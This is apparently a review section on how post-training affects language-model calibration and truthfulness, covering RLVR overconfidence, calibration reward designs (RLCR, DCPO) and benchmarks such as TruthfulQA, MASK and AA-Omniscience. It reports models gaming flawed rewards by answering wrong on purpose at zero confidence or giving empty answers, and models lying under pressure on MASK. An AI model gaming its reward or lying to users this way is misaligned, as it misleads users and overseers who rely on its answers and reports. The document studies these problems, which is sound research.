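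Later experiments come closer to the full experiment, which would train copies of a large pretrained model with RLHF and test each copy's capabilities, but that experiment does not appear to have been published. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Anthropic's data and reports general capability separately for training on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Its starting models, from the Llama and Qwen families, had already been through their developers' post-training, so it measures the effect of adding more preference data to an existing assistant, not the effect of turning a pretrained model into an assistant. Yoon and colleagues started their matched pair from a pretrained model, but they used imitation instead of RLHF and compared how helpful the answers were.

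## Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that RLHF barely changed the model's average exam score but damaged its calibration. Before RLHF, the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and afterwards it was a much worse one. Across models, calibration error correlates only weakly with capability, but that correlation can't show what happens when a developer trains one model to be both capable and well calibrated. Two groups have since studied this directly. One proved a theorem implying that accuracy and calibration are compatible, and the other proved one implying that they conflict.

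### Measuring calibration

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number or calculate the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. They then compare this confidence with how often the model's answers are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 48 (80%) right, a gap of 0.10. It is 50% confident on the other 40 and gets 12 (30%) right, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

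The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and it can be calculated without grouping the answers. In the same example, each right answer at 90% contributes 0.01, each wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81, and every answer at 50% contributes 0.25, for an average of 0.20.

A model that always states the same confidence can have a perfect ECE, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can also score well by luck. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model that was 85 to 100% confident about everything, and it looked well calibrated on a common-sense test where it got about 90% right. Researchers therefore often report a third measure, AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

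### How post-training makes models overconfident

Other models show the same pattern as GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models with up to 70 billion parameters. On the broad exam MMLU, post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the usual chat format raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

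Some of this overconfidence is unrelated to accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answer twice, once as the model's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they asked. Presenting answers as the user's reduced ECE by 10 to 26 points. Because this method changes only the question about confidence, it improves calibration without reducing accuracy.

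Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) also makes models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with the GRPO algorithm. On AIME 2024, a set of hard contest problems, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got more than half of the problems wrong.

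ECE can hide this change. Over five mathematics tests, the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 during training. It fell because accuracy rose by 11 points, not because the model became less confident, and its confidence was still far too high. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in common-sense questions and content moderation. GRPO lowered ECE, but most confidence values stayed close to 1.

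The damage to calibration is easier to see where accuracy doesn't improve. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with RLVR on one kind of question and tested it on six others, its accuracy on those six hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, measured only whether a model gave right answers more confidence than wrong answers to the same question. As accuracy improved during GRPO training, this measure steadily worsened. On AIME 2025, their 7-billion-parameter GRPO model scored 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

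Imitation training has the opposite effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that imitation training cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and direct preference optimisation made confidence less reliable. Yaldiz and colleagues also found much lower calibration error after imitation training than after GRPO, but accuracy was about 3 points lower. This comparison can't establish a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, because the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the imitation-trained models answered immediately. The extra accuracy may come from the reasoning.

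Reasoning may also explain some of the overconfidence. A model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final one, and it gives that answer a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### Why rewarding only right answers doesn't help

RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 on average, whether the model states its confidence as 10%, 60% or 100%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this objective reduces the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

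This explains why RLVR fails to correct overconfidence, but not why confidence rises. Ma and colleagues suggest a reason that applies to confidence calculated from word probabilities. GRPO makes the words of successful answers more likely, and a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Their appendix shows that spreading the probability over several correct responses earns just as much, so their claim that every optimal solution uses a single response is too strong. But spreading it earns no extra reward, and a model that has learned to concentrate its probability on one response will also do so on new questions where the response is wrong.

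GRPO also reinforces every right answer in a group equally, regardless of the model's confidence in it. CAPO, Wang and colleagues' alternative, focuses on cases where the model assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer than to a right one. In their tests, CAPO matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on most benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score for ranking right answers above wrong ones to 0.79.

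### A reward for both

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for a confidence and subtracts the squared error from the usual reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

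To find the best strategy, let p be the chance that an answer is right. The expected reward is:

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true chance. That reward is p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.20. This is the main theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards*: a model that maximises the reward is both calibrated and as accurate as it can be.

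The theorem depends on the choice of penalty. Forecasters often use a logarithmic score, which would add ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. Like the squared error, it encourages a model to state its true confidence in whatever answer it gives. But for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected reward for honesty is:

0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

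A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, because its confidence is perfectly accurate. With this reward, a model does better by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because on hard enough questions the logarithmic penalty still outweighs the bonus.

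Even the squared penalty fails if developers give it too much weight. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the penalty must not be weighted more heavily than the reward for a right answer. At twice the weight, an answer with a 40% chance of being right, given with an honest 40% confidence, earns an average of 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0, so it again scores better.

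Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next. It could also answer −1, which was never right. With the logarithmic penalty, the model answered −1 at zero confidence nearly every time, which gave it zero accuracy and a perfect ECE. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. On a realistic question-answering task, the model with the logarithmic penalty showed no sign of this behaviour, so a flawed reward does not always lead to cheating. However, Tan and colleagues found models that cheated selectively on practical datasets.

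### RLCR's results

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The RLCR model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong with its answer and then stated how confident it was. The other six tasks in the table test trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

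| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks accuracy (%) | Other tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| RLCR with logarithmic penalty | 59.5 | 0.07 | 53.6 | 0.21 |
| RLVR, then calibration reward alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower than RLVR's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on 1,000 test questions. The reward has to include correctness as well as calibration. When Damani and colleagues rewarded an already accurate model for calibration alone (last row), it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

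On the other tasks, RLCR was 2.3 points more accurate than RLVR. If that gain were reliable, calibration training would have a negative alignment tax. But the gain did not recur in Damani and colleagues' three other comparisons. On other tasks, RLCR was 1.5 points behind when they started from the open model OLMo-2, 0.1 points ahead with Qwen3-8B, and 1.6 points behind when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics instead of HotpotQA. On the tasks they trained for, RLCR was 0.2 to 0.9 points less accurate than RLVR in all four comparisons. The results fit a small loss of accuracy, or no change, better than a gain.

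RLCR also makes answers longer, which matters when comparing methods at equal compute. Its HotpotQA answers averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for RLVR. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens, with 61.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the extra writing.

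One variant did lose a lot of accuracy. Before RLCR training on mathematics, the researchers trained a model to imitate 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The result was better calibrated than ordinary RLCR, and its mathematics score hardly changed, but its accuracy on other tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for RLVR. The researchers found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. A warning against this in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from this habit, which the model picked up in mathematics training, and the rest may be forgetting caused by imitation.

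### The case for a conflict

Ma and colleagues got a less favourable result for RLCR. They trained Qwen3-8B with several methods, including their own, DCPO, and averaged the results over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None, with stated confidence | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| GRPO, with confidence from word probabilities | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| GRPO, with stated confidence | 57.4 | 0.372 |
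| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration but was 4.3 points less accurate than DCPO and 3.9 points less accurate than plain GRPO. Part of the gap with GRPO may come from asking the model to state its confidence, since the GRPO model lost 3 points when its prompt did this. But DCPO's prompt also asked for confidence, and DCPO lost no accuracy.

To explain the loss, Ma and colleagues prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. They use the same kind of test that Sun and colleagues applied to safety and reasoning, an inner product that is negative when two directions of training oppose each other. If R is whether an answer is right, φ is the model's confidence in it, and ℓ is the penalty for a gap between average confidence c and accuracy, the inner product is:

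−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ)

In an overconfident model, more confidence means a larger calibration penalty, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. If the model also tends to be more confident when it is right, the covariance between confidence and correctness is positive, and accuracy and calibration conflict. In an underconfident model with the same positive covariance, more confidence reduces the penalty, so the two goals support each other.

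Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, with 95% confidence, and incorrectly the other 60%, with 85% confidence. Its average confidence is 89%, far above its accuracy. If training for accuracy raises the share of correct answers to 50%, average confidence rises to 90%, even though better calibration would require it to fall.

In this example, though, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 49 points to 40, because accuracy rises faster than confidence. The proof omits this effect because it treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration gradient. The theorem therefore shows that accuracy training pushes an overconfident model's confidence in the wrong direction, but not that its calibration error must grow. That fits the experiment, in which GRPO made the model more confident while its ECE fell.

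### Separating the rewards

A combined reward can also reinforce mistaken reasoning. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a hard question and all eight are wrong. The model states 90% confidence in seven of them, which each receive −0.81 under RLCR, and 10% confidence in the other, which receives −0.01. Because −0.01 is far above the group's average of −0.71, training makes everything in that answer more likely, including the mistaken reasoning as well as the lower confidence that the model should learn.

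DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) prevents this by scoring the two parts of a response separately. The reasoning and final answer tokens get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence tokens get a higher reward the closer the stated confidence is to a target. In the example above, all eight pieces of reasoning would get 0, so training would reinforce none of them and would only make the low confidence more likely.

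The target is the average of two numbers: whether the answer was right, and the share of right answers in its group. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that the first suits judging a single answer, while the second suits judging how likely the model is to solve the question. Ma and colleagues combined them because a single answer's result is a noisy signal. Accuracy fell to 58.7% when they used only the first target, and using only the second maintained accuracy but raised ECE to 0.209.

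The best evidence for separation comes from removing it from DCPO, which lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. This comparison is more informative than the one with RLCR because RLCR also uses a different penalty.

RLCR's disadvantage is hard to measure precisely. On MATH-500, the largest of the five tests, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2%. The whole gap between them came from the other four tests, which are contests with only 30 to 45 problems each, although Ma and colleagues repeated the smaller tests to reduce noise. But RLCR also trailed on one set of programming problems, solving 26.7%, against 32.0% for GRPO and 31.4% for DCPO. With Qwen3-14B, RLCR scored below GRPO on all five mathematics tests, by an average of 4.5 points, while DCPO's average was about the same as GRPO's.

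### How both theorems can be true

Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible result of training, whereas Ma and colleagues' describes single training steps. An accurate and calibrated model can earn the highest reward even if many of the steps towards it improve one property at the expense of the other. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, about 120 in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and a model learning both properties from one score might still have been behind at that point.

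DCPO is the opposite case, because its reward has the wrong optimum. Tan and colleagues note that its penalty, the absolute error, does not reliably encourage calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target confidence is then 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Stating 0.8 every time gives the smallest average error, so a model that perfectly optimised this reward would be overconfident. In Ma and colleagues' tests, however, DCPO was slightly better calibrated than RLCR after 120 steps.

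Training can also fail to move a model towards the optimum. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it produces. If it always states 90% or more, it gets no training signal that 60% would earn a higher reward. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an example. Qwen3-14B was trained with an RLCR-style reward for 437 steps, but its average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little tuning, so the result doesn't show that RLCR can't work on this model. From the same starting point, imitation training brought ECE down to 0.031.

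Separating the rewards may not remove the whole conflict, because the reasoning and the confidence still depend on the same weights. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, separated the weights as well. They trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary GRPO and had a small second network predict from the model's internal activity whether each answer was right. The second network can't affect the answers, so the model keeps the accuracy it gets from GRPO. On five mathematics tests, RLCR was 9.9 points less accurate than this system, and DCPO was 5.0 points less accurate. Separating the rewards, as DCPO does, therefore removed about half of the accuracy loss in this rerun, whereas it removed all of it in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

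The separate network was also the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.096, against 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO. It added only 0.2 milliseconds to each response. So a developer can get well-calibrated confidence estimates without giving up accuracy, as long as the estimates can come from a separate network. The model's own statements about its confidence don't improve, so the method is less useful for training honesty. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models don't usually have.

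### Using confidence to choose answers

Calibration can improve accuracy when a system uses its confidence to choose between answers. Suppose a model answers the same question five times. Three attempts give 12, each with 20% confidence, and two give 15, each with 90%. A majority vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by confidence picks 15, by 1.8 to 0.6. Damani and colleagues tried both kinds of vote with their RLCR model and found the weighted one more accurate on average across seven datasets.

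Wang and colleagues tested whether better confidence training improves this kind of selection. They sampled several answers to each problem in AIME 2024 and 2025 and used the models' own word probabilities to help choose among them. CAPO scored 38.33% and GRPO 33.33% with 7-billion-parameter models, and 25.33% and 20.33% with 1.5-billion-parameter models. The 5-point gain is only three more correct answers across the two contests' 60 problems, but it was the same at both sizes.

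This is evidence for limited complementarity. The model's confidence helps the system find the right answer among several attempts, without adding to the model's knowledge of mathematics. Selection depends mainly on whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones. A model whose stated confidence is always 20 points too high could still rank its answers perfectly, so better selection doesn't prove better calibration.

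### What a test on frontier models would need

The models in the RLCR and DCPO experiments have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics and short factual questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent frontier models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

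A developer could test for a conflict by training four copies of one frontier model on the same problems with the same amount of computation. The first copy would get a reward only for right answers, the second would get RLCR's combined reward for answers and confidence, and the third would get separate rewards for the two. For the third, squared error would be a better penalty than DCPO's absolute error, because calibrated confidence minimizes the expected squared error. The fourth would train like the first, and a separate network would predict whether its answers are right. The first three copies should be asked to state a confidence throughout training and testing, so that the request can't explain a difference in accuracy between them. Another copy, trained like the first but never asked for a confidence, would show how much the request lowers accuracy.

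The tests would have to be much larger than a mathematics contest. If two models each get about 60% of questions right, it takes nearly 20,000 questions to measure the difference between them to within a percentage point, or fewer if researchers compare the models question by question. The tests should include subjects outside the training data, where RLVR harmed calibration most visibly, and long tasks in which an agent can report doubts as it works. Researchers should report ECE alongside AUROC, so that readers don't mistake a rise in accuracy for better judgement.

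The researchers should also test each copy at several points in training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models enter a "non-calibratable regime" as developers tune them further for performance, and that keeping ECE low then requires an extra penalty in training. If so, a short run could miss the conflict. It could also exaggerate the conflict if a model trained with a combined reward learns more slowly but eventually catches up.

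## What truthfulness benchmarks show

A model can be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches its accuracy, and still be untruthful in other ways. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, MASK tests whether it lies by contradicting its own beliefs, and AA-Omniscience tests whether it guesses when it lacks the answer. Their results differ on whether more capable models are more honest.

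### Popular misconceptions

In 2021, larger models looked less truthful than smaller ones. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate web text would learn its myths along with its facts, and that a larger model would learn both better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

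The best model tested on TruthfulQA answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest model in the open GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

The scoring explains some of this, because an answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" therefore passed, and smaller models gave less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow evasive answers. The choice of questions may have mattered too, because Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of them by testing drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right. However, larger models did better on plain trivia questions worded the same way, which suggests that the myths caused much of their worse performance on the benchmark.

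Lin and colleagues expected fine-tuning to improve truthfulness more than scale would. InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA showed that fine-tuning helped, but scale did too. The MASK paper notes that still larger models reversed the original trend, and *Safetywashing* likewise found a strong correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability. Larger models probably do better partly because they have learned from articles debunking myths as well as from the myths themselves, and because post-training teaches them to answer like a careful assistant instead of a typical web page. Later models may also have trained on the questions, which have been public since 2021. A high score now mostly reflects knowledge of common myths and ordinary post-training, so it is poor evidence that a model won't deceive anyone.

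### Lying under pressure

In MASK, a model lies if its statement under pressure contradicts the belief it gave when asked neutrally. Its honesty score is the share of cases in which it doesn't lie.

People wrote the 1,500 pressure prompts because automatically generated ones were poor. In some, the developer's instructions give the model a confidential fact and encourage it to tell the user something else. In others, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or defend a false statement it has already made. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. To check whether these were lies, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

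Across models, accuracy rose with training compute while honesty fell. The scoring may partly explain the fall. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, it has no clear belief, so nothing it states can count as a lie. Smaller models are inconsistent more often, so fewer of their statements can count as lies. Other versions of the measure gave weaker but still negative correlations. Ren and colleagues are confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

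In October 2026, honesty scores on the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, ranged from about 42 to 96 out of 100 on 500 questions kept private. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 with reasoning switched on, and the more powerful Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9. The best score had hardly changed in a year, as the top score on an earlier version of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *MASK*, was 96.1 in September 2025. The scoring counts evasive answers and unclear beliefs as honest, and these make up roughly 25 to 35% of responses, so a score of 96 doesn't mean that a model told the truth 96% of the time.

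The leaderboard also suggests that honesty depends more on how developers train a model than on how capable it is. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both came out in February 2025 but scored 56.9 and 72.3. Reasoning before answering raised Claude's score to 82.1, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7 with little reasoning and 46.8 with a lot, a difference within the margin of error. More reasoning therefore does not reliably make a model more honest, even though it helps with many hard problems.

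### Guessing and admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures what models do when they don't know a fact. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models answer without web search or other tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention or partly correct answer earns nothing. The net score is total points as a percentage of the number of questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

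The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, and it can be high even if wrong answers are fairly rare. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then:

net score = 100 × [A − H(1 − A)]

Suppose a model has 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. It fails to answer 46% of the questions correctly, and 88% of those failures are wrong answers, so it answers about 40% of all questions incorrectly. Its net score is about 13. With the same accuracy but a 10% hallucination rate, its net score would be about 49.

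When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. The table compares some of those models with two of the leaders on 1 November 2026, using data from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Asterisks mark figures calculated with the formula.

| Model | Date | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers (% of questions) | Net score |
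|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 81 | 49* | −10* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 48 | 31* | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16 | 26 | 22* | −6* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59* | 11 | 5* | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68 | 69* | 22* | 46 |

Scores from the two dates are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise in the best net score from 5 to 54 probably understates the progress. The change should affect hallucination rates less, since removing a question that a model answered correctly lowers its accuracy but does not change its hallucination rate. The lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% to 4% (Gemini 4 Argon).

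Training on the published questions, which make up a tenth of the original set, seems unlikely to explain much of this progress. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### Do the two improve together?

The best models of 2026 answer more questions correctly than those of 2025, and some also guess much less, but different models lead on each measure. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but has a better net score because it guesses far less. Gemini 4 Argon guesses least, but its net score isn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

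At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) also reported that larger open models tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable. The older Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger and generally more capable Kimi K2 models on net score because it guessed less.

A developer's newer model can guess more often than its predecessor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but it would have scored higher on a test that counts only correct answers.

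A model can recognize the limits of its knowledge without expressing them. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate answers to HotpotQA questions. Afterward, the model was much less likely to admit ignorance. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a question was answerable. The classifier still worked well on the fine-tuned model, even when it had been trained on the original. The fine-tuned model had kept its internal signal of which questions were answerable but acted on it less often.

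About 60 steps of further training restored much of the lost honesty. The team also developed a more targeted repair, which resets the parts of the network that matter most for honesty and least for the new task, then adjusts them to fit the rest. This widened the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable questions and how often it declined answerable ones in four of five tests, and narrowed it in the fifth. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%. At least in a model of this size, developers can change how often the model declines to answer with little effect on its accuracy.

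### Why models learn to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing.

The problem begins in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts that a pretrained model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we would expect the model to invent answers for at least about 20% of all birthdays. Post-training could teach it to admit ignorance instead.

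Most tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading, including GPQA and SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

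They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing tests and stating it in the instructions. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 at 75%, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident should answer at the 50% threshold, where it would gain 0.2 points on average, and abstain at the 75% threshold, where it would lose 0.6.

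AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, but its prompt doesn't state that threshold. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one may differ only because they interpret "confident" differently. If the instructions state it, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

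Behavioural calibration is closely related to training models to state their confidence as a number. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which also makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above the threshold t. Averaging that reward over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

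The argument about grading explains why a developer who wants high scores would end up with a model that guesses, but not how much of any actual model's guessing comes from grading. Measuring that requires changing the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

### How much accuracy abstention costs

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two small open models on factual questions with GRPO. One version used a two-way reward, which gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other used a three-way reward, which gave 0 for abstaining.

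The difference matters when none of a model's several attempts at a question is right. Under the two-way reward, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn −1, so training makes neither more likely. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If one of the attempts is right, the right answer becomes more likely under either reward.

The table gives averages over four sets of questions. In half of the tests, the models also received documents that might contain the answer.

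| Model | Correct before training (%) | After two-way reward | After three-way reward | Wrong before training (%) | After two-way reward | After three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with documents | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with documents | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 18.8 |

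The two-way reward produced the most correct answers in every row and almost eliminated abstention. Compared with the two-way reward, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 29 to 58 percentage points and correct answers by 6 to 10 points. Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Wei and colleagues emphasise that their method can improve accuracy, but it improved on the untrained models in only one of the four rows.

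They also changed the reward for abstaining, using Llama with documents on one of the four sets. The accuracy figures below follow from their other results.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. Raising it further to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1, so the model was now giving up more correct answers than wrong ones. If the reward is high enough, training can fail altogether.

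The method of teaching abstention also matters. R-Tuning, one alternative that Wei and colleagues tested, trains a model by imitation to reply "I don't know" to training questions it failed to answer correctly in 256 attempts. On GSM8K, whose mathematics problems are unlike the training data, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-way reward got 84.6% right, slightly more than the 83.0% it got before training.

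The same incentive appears in mathematics training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. All the problems had answers, so abstaining never earned a reward. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in a separate test before training and 8% afterwards.

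They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for replying "I don't know" to those. For example, one altered problem is to find how many words a speech should contain, but it omits information needed to work that out. The table compares ordinary training with this mixed training, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined: ordinary (%) | Mixed | Accuracy: ordinary (%) | Mixed |
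|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 73 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 90 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
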